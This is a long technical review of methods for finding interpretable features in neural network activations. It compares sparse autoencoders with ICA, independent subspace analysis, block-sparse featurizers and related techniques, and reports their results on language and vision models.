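| Spare latents | Splitting into combinations | Splitting and absorption |

The entries for spare latents and correlated features are based mainly on loss calculations. Trained toy models provide evidence that sparse autoencoders can recover correlated features and that they merge features when they have too few latents. Setting L0 too high also causes mixing, but the reasons are less clear. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) can generate larger data sets with both correlations and hierarchies, which would allow more realistic tests.

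Correlation alone therefore isn't enough to cause merging or splitting. It leads to merging when the autoencoder has too few latents or too few can be active at once, and it makes splitting more favorable when latents are plentiful. Strict hierarchy, by contrast, causes an error even at the correct width.

A language model SAE probably has several of these problems at once. It can lack latents for thousands of rare features and still have enough to absorb parts of the common ones. Widening it reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which also train nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, reduce absorption but hedge more because the inner parts are narrow. Raising L0 above the low values used in most public SAEs looks more promising, since both absorption and the mixing of correlated features get worse when too few latents are active.

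## Does ICA work on language model activations?

ICA avoids some of the choices that cause errors in SAEs. It has no sparsity penalty, and it returns at most one component per dimension of the layer. But it forces its components to be uncorrelated, which should make it work much less well on text. For years researchers treated ICA as a weak baseline for language models. More recent work found that most of its components are easy to interpret, although this doesn't show that the underlying features are independent.

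### Word counts and word embeddings

In *WordICA*, Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010) applied ICA to counts of neighbouring words. For each of 100 words in a mailing-list archive, they counted how often each of 2,000 common words came directly after it. Such counts are sparse and therefore strongly non-Gaussian. Ten components fitted to the logarithms of these counts corresponded reasonably well to linguistic categories. The usual method at the time, singular value decomposition, finds the directions of largest variance, and ICA only rotates the space those directions span. Each full set of components therefore contains the same information, so ICA helps only for interpreting individual components.

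In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied ICA to word embeddings, the lists of numbers a trained model uses to represent words, instead of to counts. In 300-dimensional embeddings, "ferrari" had high values on both a component for cars and a component for Italy. They also scored how clearly an unrelated word stood out from a component's top five words. ICA scored 1.57, compared with 1.26 for varimax (another way of choosing the rotation) and 1.13 for principal components.

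They also fitted ICA separately to embeddings for seven languages and paired the components using translated words. Components for first names, ships, plants and meals appeared in every language. When they used the paired components to translate English words, the top answer was right 19% of the time, compared with under 1% for principal components and 85% for a map fitted directly to translation pairs.

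These matches are good evidence that the components reflect how people use words and are not accidents of one fit, but weaker evidence that each component is a single source. If genetics and disease are correlated in every language, ICA could return the same mixture of them each time.

### A weak baseline

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared ICA with SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model. *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, an earlier post by the same group, describes how they scored interpretability. GPT-4 reads five text fragments that strongly activate a latent and writes an explanation. GPT-3.5 then uses the explanation to predict the latent's activations on ten other fragments, five of them random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

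SAE latents scored much higher than ICA components in the early layers, but about the same in layer 4, and SAEs had little advantage over any baseline in the final layer. Because ICA converged slowly, Cunningham and colleagues fitted it to about 4 million activations per layer, but trained the SAEs on 10 to 50 million. One of the researchers explained in the comments on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions*, a forum post about the paper, that the team had found no working GPU version of ICA. He thought that more data might improve the ICA baseline, but that it would still miss rare features because ICA can't learn an overcomplete dictionary.

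### Making FastICA converge

Liu and Han got much better results with only one million activations per layer, so the amount of data was probably not the main problem. They used activations from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They made three changes to the standard procedure.

One of Liu and Han's changes is to divide every activation by its own length before centring, so that a few tokens with extremely large activations can't dominate the whitening step. A token whose activation is 100 times the typical length adds about 10,000 times as much to the covariance matrix. Dividing by the length also makes a feature's score depend on what else is active. For example, if genetics and disease have perpendicular directions and both have strength 1, the division reduces each to 0.71.

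They also relaxed the stopping rule. FastICA normally counts as converged only when every direction has almost stopped moving between updates, so a single oscillating direction out of 768 is enough to reject a layer. When a layer fails this test, Liu and Han accept it if 95% of the directions have settled, and flag the others as unstable. The table gives the number of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers that passed:

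| Activations | Every direction must settle | 95% is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2 | 6 |
| Divided by their length | 8 | 10 |

If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again.

Convergence doesn't show that the directions are meaningful. Nine layers passed the strict test with just 1,000 activations, which is far too few to rule out noise. Whitened activations in 768 dimensions have an average squared length of 768, so with 1,000 samples, the direction through one typical sample has an excess kurtosis of at least 587, even if the data are pure noise. With a million samples, that sample adds only about 0.6, so a high kurtosis is informative.

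The method still takes little compute compared with training SAEs. Liu and Han note that each SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

### What do the components respond to?

As with the fMRI maps, ICA should find sparse features easily. We can quantify this with a model from *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), in which a sparse source is usually zero and has a Gaussian value when active. If the source is active with probability p, its excess kurtosis is 3(1/p − 1), which is 27 when p is 10% and 297 when p is 1%. One of Liu and Han's components in GPT-2 Small, which responds to the word "after", has an excess kurtosis of 298.

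To find out how many components are interpretable, they sampled 50 settled components from each model. An annotator read the strongest examples of each component, wrote a label, and tested the label on new prompts. For example, a component in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small seemed to respond to video-game talk. It scored 16.4 on a sentence about a tank that fails to "kite" (lead enemies around), but −0.3 on a sentence with the same structure about a manager who fails to delegate.

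| Confidence in the label | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3.5 2B Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 44 | 43 | 40 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Unclear | 1 | 2 | 5 |

A second annotator wrote new prompts to test the 127 high-confidence labels and found that 121 were supported and six were partly supported. About two-thirds of all components responded to particular words, spellings or short phrases. The rest responded to things like citations, immigration policy or a repeated section heading.

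Interpretability was closely related to kurtosis. Ten of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, and nine of those had low-confidence or unclear labels, compared with six of the other 140. The annotation tool displayed each component's kurtosis, which might have influenced the annotators, but the difference is probably too large for that to explain all of it. ICA has to return a full set of perpendicular directions in the whitened space, so it returns some along which it found little structure.

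Kurtosis also favours features that need little context. Liu and Han measured how many tokens, counting back from the current one, a component needs before it becomes active. Components with higher kurtosis needed fewer, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. The formula would suggest this if broad themes are active more often than individual words. A direction for genetics would then have lower kurtosis than one for "after".

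The audit shows that people can describe ICA components, but it is a poor test for merging. For the earlier 100 articles on genetics and disease, one ICA component was "genetics minus disease", which is positive on the ten articles about genetics alone, negative on the ten about disease alone, and zero on the 20 about both. Liu and Han's annotators labelled only the side with the strongest example. If they had labelled the positive side of this component, they would have seen only genetics articles, and prompts about genetics alone would have confirmed the label. Only a prompt about both subjects would have exposed the mistake. The audit also covers only ICA components, so it can't show whether SAE latents would have done better or worse.

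### Prediction and intervention

Liu and Han next used two tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs. Sparse probing selects the k latents or components that best separate one class of texts, such as world news, from the others, and trains a linear classifier on only those. ICA components can be negative, so Liu and Han split each into a positive and a negative side and let the benchmark select between them.

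Across eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with public SAEs. It consistently did better than principal components and ITDA, a method that builds dictionaries with little training. In layer 12 of Gemma, it also beat Matryoshka SAEs restricted to their smaller inner dictionaries. ICA's success may be partly because a compact basis has fewer components to split a topic across. If an SAE divides world news among 20 latents, any five of them will miss many of the articles.

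The other test, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether removing a few components affects only the intended class. The benchmark trains a classifier for every class, sets the N components most associated with one class to zero, and compares the effect on that class's classifier with the effect on the others. ICA did better than public SAEs in all three models when N was small or medium. With larger N, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes did better. ICA has far fewer components than the SAEs, so removing the same number takes away a much larger share of them, which makes it harder to avoid affecting other classes.

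Liu and Han warn against relying on the perturbation result alone, and cite a 2026 audit by Chanin that found the test sensitive to its settings. Neither test requires components to match individual features. In the 100 articles, "genetics plus disease" has a correlation of 0.87 with each subject, so it would help a classifier for genetics even though it combines two subjects. The perturbation test would penalise it only if disease were also one of the classes.

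### Do ICA and SAEs find the same directions?

For each ICA component, Liu and Han found the SAE decoder direction with the largest absolute cosine similarity to it. In the annotated samples, the median similarity was between 0.42 and 0.44 in all three models, and individual values ranged from 0.08 to 0.75. The best match among 16,000 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.09, so the partial match mentioned earlier is not due to chance. In the examples with the lowest overlap, the nearest SAE latent was inactive on the text that most activated the component.

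SAE latents and ICA components also differ in how their activations spread over a sentence. In a sentence about depositing a check at a bank, most of the SAE latents peaked at one token or a short span. An ICA component for finance became active around "bank" and stayed active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

ICA directions had higher kurtosis than SAE decoder directions, which had higher kurtosis than random ones. ICA's higher kurtosis means little because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The comparison also measures activations along each SAE's decoder directions, where overlapping features interfere, rather than the values of the latents. The difference between SAE and random directions is more informative because SAE training doesn't directly reward kurtosis. This difference suggests that ICA and SAEs pick up some of the same structure.

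### More features than components

Comon's proof that ICA recovers independent sources doesn't apply when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. To see what ICA can do in that case, take three independent, equally rare features with directions at 120° to one another in a plane. All directions in the plane have the same kurtosis, so a method based on kurtosis has no basis for choosing a rotation. The log-cosh contrast does prefer some rotations. Up to scale, its two outputs are

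f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃  and  0.87(f₂ − f₃)

or the same with the features exchanged. When one feature is active at a time, the positive side of the second output indicates f₂ and the negative side f₃. Someone who inspects both sides could therefore find all three features, even though there are only two components. But the component's direction is 30° away from the direction of f₂ and, with its sign reversed, 30° from that of f₃. Adding it to the activations would not produce either feature cleanly.

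Signed scores thus raise the limit to two features per dimension at best, still far fewer than the latents in a large SAE. Liu and Han acknowledge that ICA can't provide that many features. They recommend using it for a first look at a layer, to help decide where training an SAE is worthwhile, and suggest trying overcomplete versions of ICA.

### The dependence that remains

Topographic ICA makes use of the dependence that remains between ICA's components, which Hyvärinen and colleagues describe as "often not at all independent" in practice. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured this dependence for the 300 components of a set of word embeddings. For components with mean zero and unit variance, they computed

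E[sᵢ²sⱼ²]

This equals 1 if the two components are independent, and is higher if they tend to be large on the same words, whatever their signs. It would be 1.64 for the earlier pair of signals with a shared activity level of 1 or 3.

The components for dishes and beer scored 1.93, while the component for dishes and one for statesmen and philosophers scored 0.99. A component for DNA and one for acids scored 2.32, largely because of words such as "ribose" and "deoxyribose", which are high on both. Strongly linked components tend to have related meanings. In a test with 100 components, GPT-4o mini judged a component's top words closer to those of its most strongly linked partner 69% of the time, and closer to those of a weakly linked component 27%. For the fifth most strongly linked partner, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%.

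The scores are easier to interpret if we imagine each component is either zero or has a fixed size with a random sign. E[sᵢ²sⱼ²] is then the ratio of how often two components are active together to how often they would be by chance. If dishes and beer were each active on 2% of words, they would both be active on 0.04% of words by chance, and on 0.077% with a score of 1.93. Fewer than 4% of the "dishes" words would also be "beer" words.

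ICA fits its components to be as independent as possible, so the small dependence that remains shows only how far ICA fell short of full independence. It can greatly understate how dependent the original sources were. In the earlier case where s₂ = 0.5s₁ + 0.866e, the two sources had a correlation of 0.5, but ICA's outputs were independent.

The dependence between components can still be useful for organising them. Oyama and colleagues took the 150 components that were easiest to interpret and drew a maximum spanning tree, which connects all of them through the set of links with the largest total score. The components for spacecraft, aircraft and ships ended up next to one another, as did those for software licences, Windows and processors. Unlike Bach and Jordan's tree-dependent model, this method doesn't adjust the components to fit the tree. The tree keeps only 149 of the 11,175 possible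 links, and one can draw such a tree for any set of scores, so it is a convenient summary but doesn't show that the dependence between meanings has the form of a tree.

### Independent features or non-Gaussian directions?

Kurtosis depends only on the distribution of a single component. Two features that are each active on 1% of tokens can both have an excess kurtosis of 297 whether they are independent or always active together. Liu and Han's results on kurtosis and interpretability are therefore compatible with strongly dependent features.

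Liu and Han didn't measure the remaining dependence between their components, and Oyama and colleagues measured it only in word embeddings. But dependence seems very likely in language models too. Liu and Han's list of the strongest components for one financial use of "bank" in layer 2 of GPT-2 Small includes separate components for business, organisations and payment. Such components probably occur together far more often than they would by chance.

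The results therefore support the view that many interpretable directions are non-Gaussian, and that ICA can find them even when the features are not independent. ICA works on sparse brain maps in fMRI for the same reason. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list independent features as the best use case for ICA, and leave open how much potential it has beyond being a simple baseline. Independence is the right condition for trusting a component as a recovered source, but it is too strict for exploration, where an analyst can test each direction afterwards. Those tests should include texts in which related subjects appear together, because ICA is most likely to return a plausible mixture when features are correlated.

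## Does grouping directions into subspaces work on activations?

Each ICA component or SAE latent represents one direction, but some features occupy a plane or a larger subspace. Independent subspace analysis (ISA) allowed for such features, as long as the data had at least as many dimensions as the sources. Since 2025, researchers have applied similar ideas to neural networks, and most of the new methods also work with overcomplete dictionaries. These methods recover some multidimensional features as single units, but they can bundle separate features together.

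### Weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. A single direction isn't enough to represent a cycle, because placing the days in order along a line would put two neighbouring days at opposite ends. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show these circles in the language model Mistral-7B. Moving an activation around the circle changes how likely the model is to predict each day or month.

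An ordinary SAE has to cover the circle with separate latents. If N latents point in evenly spaced directions and only one can be active at a time, every point on the circle is within 180°/N of a latent, and the largest error is sin(180°/N) times the radius. Keeping the error within 10% of the radius takes 32 latents, and within 5% takes 63.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version for a d-dimensional feature when at most k latents can be active for it. If k is smaller than d, the number of latents needed grows at least in proportion to

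(1/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where ε is the permitted error relative to the feature's size. For a four-dimensional feature and one active latent, halving the error multiplies this bound by eight. Once k reaches d, d latents are enough.

A similar jump occurred in synthetic data with four features active at once. With an L0 of 64, or 16 latents per active feature, a TopK SAE spread each 16-dimensional feature over about 32 latents. Halving L0 raised this to 647 latents and made reconstruction much worse. Four-dimensional features used about eight latents at both settings.

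### Why an L1 penalty favours extra latents

Allowing more active latents doesn't solve the problem for an SAE with an L1 penalty. Four latents at right angles can reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1 exactly, with an average L1 norm of 1.27. Eight evenly spaced latents reduce this to 1.05 and sixteen to 1.01, so the extra latents lower the loss even though they span the same plane.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove this for any number of dimensions above one. They start with perpendicular latents that span the feature's subspace, and minimise half the squared error plus λ times the L1 norm of the code. As in Dorrell's argument about spare latents, the penalty shrinks each active latent by λ, but here a single feature is enough to cause splitting. With λ = 0.1, an activation of (0.6, 0.8) gets the code (0.5, 0.7), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1). Adding a latent lowers the loss if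 the error's component along its direction is larger than λ. The component along the diagonal is 0.14, so adding a diagonal latent lowers the loss.

In general, if the new direction has coordinates c₁, …, c_d and length 1, the component is λΣ|cᵢ| for activations whose coordinates have matching signs and are all larger than λ. This exceeds λ unless the new direction coincides with an existing one. The proof assumes the best possible code for each input and doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

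### Sparsity on blocks

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose block-sparse featurizers, which divide the latents into G blocks of b latents each:

x = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G + ε

Here z_g holds the b values of block g, and D_g holds its b directions. The encoder computes all the values, keeps the k blocks with the largest norms, and sets the others to zero. For example, a block with values (0.6, 0.8) has a norm of 1 and ranks above a block with values (0.9, 0), even though 0.9 is the largest single value. Values can be negative because the encoder omits the ReLU, which would restrict each block to part of its subspace.

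As in ISA, the choice of axes within a block is arbitrary, and the norm doesn't depend on it. Fel and colleagues also derive the method from a prior in which each block is independently either zero or uniformly distributed within a ball. For a known dictionary, the most probable code minimises

½‖x − Σ_g z_g D_g‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

The prior treats blocks as independent, but the data can outweigh it, as with the L1 penalty in an SAE.

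The experiments cover three variants. The vanilla version learns its encoder and decoder separately. The Grassmannian version requires the directions within each block to be perpendicular unit vectors and uses them for both encoding and decoding, with one learned scale factor. The group lasso version shrinks the norm of every block and drops blocks whose norm reaches zero, so the number of active blocks can vary.

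A synthetic test had 128 features in 128 dimensions, with four active at a time. Half the features were straight lines and the rest were shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals, so together they needed about 240 dimensions. The best-matching block recovered between 93% and 97% of a feature's variance on average. An SAE recovered 53%, even though each feature was matched to as many SAE latents as it had dimensions. The active features were chosen uniformly at random, so the test doesn't show how blocks handle features that tend to occur together.

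They also tried the method on InceptionV1, an image classifier with well-studied curve-detecting neurons. Each neuron or SAE latent responded to a narrow range of orientations, but one 16-dimensional block responded to all of them. As a curve turned through a full circle, 59% of the block's variance followed a loop that went around once, 18% followed one that went around twice, and 12% followed one that went around three times. In a control with a single loop plus noise, the second and third loops each accounted for only 0.04% of the variance.

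### How large should a block be?

Reconstruction always improves with larger blocks, so it can't be used to choose the block size. Fel and colleagues instead count the bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy, including which blocks are active, their values, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. Specifying what is active takes far fewer bits with blocks. Naming 8 active blocks out of 4,096 takes 81 bits, compared with 247 bits for naming 24 active latents out of 12,288.

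On DINOv3, a large vision model, the Grassmannian variant gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. For the vanilla variant, the best block size was between one and three dimensions, and a one-dimensional block is an SAE latent. The evidence for multidimensional blocks therefore depends partly on the variant.

Fel and colleagues conclude that DINOv3's features have about three dimensions on average, because a measure called stable rank levelled off near three even when blocks had 16 dimensions. Stable rank gives most weight to the strongest direction. Effective rank, which they also report, counts weaker directions more fully, and by that measure the vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used about ten of the 16 dimensions. The estimate of three therefore roughly describes where most of the variance lies and leaves out weaker dimensions that the blocks also use.

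Extra dimensions also complicate comparisons with SAEs. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares three-dimensional blocks with SAE latents in a model that controls a robot arm. The researchers told the model to pick up one object, then edited as few features as possible to redirect the arm to another. When they edited the model's representation of the instruction, about two blocks achieved 84% of the full effect, and 3.5 latents achieved 82%. When they edited its representation of the image, 20 blocks achieved 85%, and 36 latents achieved 97%. Both edits used fewer blocks than latents, but the blocks changed more dimensions (about 6 versus 3.5 for the instruction, and 60 versus 36 for the image).

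### Subspace-aware SAEs in language models

Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would suit language less well than vision. Dalili and Mahdavi tried a similar architecture on language models and added a penalty on the size of each block's subspace. If E_k and D_k are the encoder and decoder of block k, they minimise

average ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σₖ ‖DₖEₖ‖\*

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the block passes on each direction. It works like an L1 penalty on dimensions, shrinking directions that contribute little to reconstruction towards zero. In synthetic data, the penalty lowered the effective rank of blocks for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, and left blocks for eight-dimensional features at about 7.9. So it reduces excess rank but doesn't determine a feature's true dimension.

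This objective provably recovers a feature's subspace under strong assumptions: only one feature exists, its activations are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius t in d dimensions, each block has at least d latents, only one block can be active, and λ is below t²/d. Every optimal solution then sends almost all activations to a single block that spans exactly the feature's subspace.

For example, on a circle of radius 1 with λ = 0.1, using one block gives a loss of 0.19. If one block handles all points within 45° of the horizontal axis and another handles the rest, the loss is at least 0.33, because the points in each block still vary in both dimensions and the penalty applies to both blocks. The theorem therefore shows that the penalty discourages splitting a feature across blocks, but it can't show whether blocks keep different features apart, because the model has only one feature.

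Dalili and Mahdavi trained 4,096 blocks of six latents for GPT-2 Small, with 20 blocks active per token. They compared these blocks with three types of SAE that had the same number of latents and the same average L0. The table gives the best SAE result in each row.

| | Best SAE | Subspace-aware SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption of first-letter features | 21.7% | 11.3% |
| Absorption across ten families of concepts, such as weekdays and colours | 46.4% | 23.9% |
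| Accuracy in predicting the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Preservation of the model's predictions | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 88.4% | 83.2% |

The third row is the strongest evidence for blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi selected either one block or up to six SAE latents that best detected a family, then used the values of that block or those latents to predict which member of the family was present. Both methods had the same number of dimensions, so the result suggests that a block keeps more of a family's internal structure together than individual latents do.

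The absorption results are less clear. For concept families, the researchers compared whole blocks with single latents. The first-letter test scores single latents for both methods, but all the latents in an active block are usually nonzero, so they are less likely than SAE latents to switch off completely. The advantage also depends on sparsity, since at an L0 of 60 the best SAE had slightly less first-letter absorption than the blocks.

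Blocks also affect the model's output. In Mistral-7B, removing the weekday block's subspace from an activation lowered the probability of a weekday name from 90% to 45%. In other prompts, adding a vector from this subspace raised that probability from 5% to 80%, while control vectors never raised it above 12%.

### Dividing the whole space

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) uses neighbor distance minimization, which rotates the activation space and divides its coordinates into subspaces instead of learning a dictionary. The method looks for the rotation that minimizes the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbor within each subspace, summed over all subspaces.

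The idea is that many features are mutually exclusive. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "a". A subspace for the previous token could hold many features along overlapping directions. Because only one is active at a time, every activation in the subspace would lie on one of a few lines, and most would have a close neighbour. A wrong rotation mixes this subspace with others, which moves neighbours further apart.

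Neighbour distance is also a rough measure of entropy. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole space, so lowering the entropy of the subspaces makes them less dependent on one another. This is essentially ISA's objective without whitening, so the subspaces can be correlated but must be perpendicular in the original activation space.

Huang and Hahn choose the subspace sizes during training. They start with small, equal subspaces, estimate the mutual information between pairs, and merge two subspaces if their mutual information divided by their combined number of dimensions exceeds a threshold. In language models, they start with at least 32 dimensions per subspace, so GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions can hold at most 24 subspaces. This division is far too coarse to separate features such as genetics and disease.

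They tested the result on two GPT-2 circuits that other researchers had worked out, one for tracking names in a sentence and one for comparing years. In each of five tests, they replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from a different input and measured the effect on the output. If a subspace holds a variable such as the previous token, nearly all the effect should come from that subspace. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the effect is spread evenly and close to 1 when one subspace accounts for all of it.

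Neighbor distance minimization averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built by clustering SAE latents and 0.21 for a random rotation. These averages include scores adjusted for the size and variance of the subspaces. Without the adjustments, the SAE clusters did better on two of the five tests. Huang and Hahn report results for the hyperparameters that did best on these tests, so the margin may be somewhat too large.

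A test on a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, used prompts that first state falsely that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then ask which field he won it in. The model can answer by copying "Literature" from the prompt or by recalling "Physics". One 256-dimensional subspace affected only recall, and one 64-dimensional one affected only copying. The method had no information about this distinction, so the result is good evidence that some of the subspaces match variables the model uses.

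### Comparison with independent subspace analysis

| | What is independent? | What is sparse? | Overcomplete? | How is block size chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISA | Groups of sources | Nothing, in the general model | No | By the researcher, or from the dependence between components |
| Block-sparse featurizers | Blocks, but only in the prior | The number of active blocks | Yes | By the researcher, with description length as a guide |
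| Subspace-aware SAEs | No independence assumption | The number of active blocks | Yes | The researcher sets a maximum and the nuclear norm reduces it |
| Neighbor distance minimization | Subspaces, as far as possible | Features within a subspace, ideally one at a time | Only within a subspace | By merging subspaces with high mutual information |

Neighbor distance minimization is closest to ISA, since both look for groups with little dependence between them. The two block methods look for groups that are rarely active. This lets them find blocks whose dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the space, but they don't have ISA's guarantee that the irreducible groups are unique.

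Existing guarantees for overcomplete blocks mostly assume a known dictionary. Dalili and Mahdavi cite one under which a greedy algorithm finds all the active blocks in noise-free data if there are fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) of them, where μ is the largest cosine between directions in different blocks. If μ = 0.1, the guarantee covers up to five active blocks. Like the null space property for single latents, this condition depends only on the directions, not on how often blocks occur together.

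### Features still split across blocks

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (August 2026) tested the Grassmannian version on a similar set of 128 synthetic features. They used 256 three-dimensional blocks and let four be active, matching the number of active features. The table shows the average share of a feature's variance that each method recovered.

| | Independent features | Correlated features |
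|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE latents, grouped afterwards by one of two methods | 0.60 or 0.65 | 0.41 or 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping SAE latents after training resembles the ISA shortcut of running ICA first and then grouping its components. Grouping after training worked fairly well when features were independent, but when they were correlated, it put latents from different features in the same group. Learning the groups during training avoided this problem.

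The blocks still did worse than in Fel and colleagues' test, where a search chose the best settings for each method. This was mainly because features were split across blocks, usually exactly two, which covered nearly perpendicular parts of the feature. Splitting happened even with independent features and with only 128 blocks. Allowing eight active blocks instead of four made the splitting worse, and no feature then fitted in one block. But across ten training runs, every feature fitted in a single block at least once, so the splits seem to come from training, not the features themselves.

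Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting with a rule called Tournament Top-K. After a warm-up period, the encoder goes through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest and skips any block that overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. Two blocks that share a feature are then selected on different inputs, so each learns to represent the whole feature. Their overlap grows, and once it passes a second threshold, the block with more wins permanently excludes the other. On correlated features, the rule raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

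They found no similar fix for merging. Some three-dimensional blocks held up to three unrelated one-dimensional features. They tried offering blocks of different sizes, but all four methods of selecting among them failed. Features settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there, even though a correct assignment would have given a lower loss.

### Guiding blocks with labels

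*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) uses labelled photographs to concentrate each object in one block. It initialises one block per object category from the activations of image patches that show that category. Two extra loss terms then train the block to reconstruct the difference between the object and its surroundings, and to be active where the object is.

On DINOv3, the share of this difference that a single block reconstructs rose from 21.4% to 42.8%, while the share of all variance that the dictionary explains fell from 80.4% to 76.9%. A dog differs from its background in fur, shape and colour, which could all be separate features, so the low starting figure doesn't necessarily mean that ordinary blocks split features. Labels can force these into one block even if the network doesn't treat them as one feature.

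Guidance partly carried over to categories whose labels the researchers withheld during training. At a false-positive rate of about 5%, the best guided block for such a category detected it in 66% of the images that contained it, compared with 57% for ordinary blocks. In a separate test, AI reviewers found a specific shared theme in 93% of pairs of image patches that strongly activated the same guided block, compared with 60% for ordinary blocks. Because AI reviewers rather than people judged the pairs, these percentages are more useful for comparing methods than as absolute measures of interpretability.

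### True groups or bundles?

Blocks seem to recover true groups when a feature varies continuously, such as the orientation of a curve or the position of a month in the year. Researchers knew which shape to expect there and found it within a single block. But finding several features in one block is weak evidence that they belong together, because block sparsity favors putting features in the same block.

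In the 100 articles on genetics and disease, putting both subjects in one two-dimensional block cuts the number of block activations from 60 to 40, the same saving that an SAE made by adding a joint latent. Co-occurrence increases this saving, but bundling would still save some activations if the subjects were independent. ISA would also group the two correlated subjects, but it would separate them if they were independent. The nuclear norm doesn't help here because, when the directions are perpendicular, its total is the same whether or not the subjects share a block.

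One of Dalili and Mahdavi's blocks in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region of its six-dimensional space. These separate regions are compatible with the block being a single feature for time or several features that the training objective packed together.

A better check is to look for activations where two candidate features are present together. If the features are different values of one variable, such as the previous token being "the" or "a", no activation should lie at their sum. Activations for articles on both genetics and disease would lie at the sum of those two features. This gives the parallelogram that bounded component analysis relies on, so the analyst can still identify the two directions inside the block.

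## Does modelling the dependence between features help?

Subspace methods put dependent features into one block. The alternative is to keep dependent features, such as genetics and disease, as separate latents and model how they depend on each other, as the correlated topic model did for topics. Some SAEs model dependence between different features in one activation, while others model how a feature persists from one token or image patch to the next. Both approaches change what SAEs learn, but it is often unclear how much of the improvement comes from the dependence model.

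### Matryoshka SAEs put general features first

A Matryoshka SAE trains several nested dictionaries at once. The first 1,000 latents might form the innermost dictionary, the first 4,000 the next, and all 16,000 the outermost. Each has to reconstruct the activations by itself, so the loss is

Σₘ ( ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λ‖z₁…ₘ‖₁ )

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and the sum runs over the sizes of the nested dictionaries. The first latents have to be useful without the later ones, which favours general features.

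Of the 100 articles, 40 are about genetics, and ten of those are also about gene therapy. Suppose the inner dictionary has only the genetics latent and the outer one also has a latent for gene therapy. If the genetics latent stops firing on gene therapy articles, the outer dictionary can still reconstruct everything, but the inner one reconstructs nothing on those ten articles, and its squared error rises from 10 to 20. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1, absorption saves only about 1.6 in penalties, so it no longer lowers the total loss.

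However, the inner dictionary now has one latent for two features, the condition for hedging. If we ignore the penalty, the sum of the two errors is lowest when the genetics latent contains 0.16 of gene therapy per unit of genetics. This is about half the share in a single-latent SAE, because mixing also increases the outer dictionary's error on articles about genetics alone. Giving the inner error a quarter of the weight reduces the share to 0.07, but absorption then adds less to the loss. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. They got better latents by tuning the weights of the nested losses, though neither problem disappeared.

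The nested losses change the learned directions but don't model which latents occur together, so any improvement comes from the extra reconstruction terms.

### KronSAE builds latents from pairs

Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, build co-occurrence into the encoder. Their KronSAE divides the latents into groups called heads. Each head computes a few "base" values uᵢ and "extension" values vⱼ from the activation, then combines every pair:

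zᵢⱼ = √(uᵢvⱼ) if uᵢ and vⱼ are both positive, and 0 otherwise

A KronSAE head with four base values and four extension values has 16 latents. Each latent pairs one base value with one extension value and can fire only when both are positive. A TopK step then keeps the largest latents across all heads. If the base value responds to genetics and the extension value to medical treatment, their latent could represent gene therapy. In a KronSAE for Gemma-2-2B, one base value responded to the suffix "-like", to compass directions and to spiritual ideas. Combining it with three different extension values gave a separate latent for each of these three subjects.

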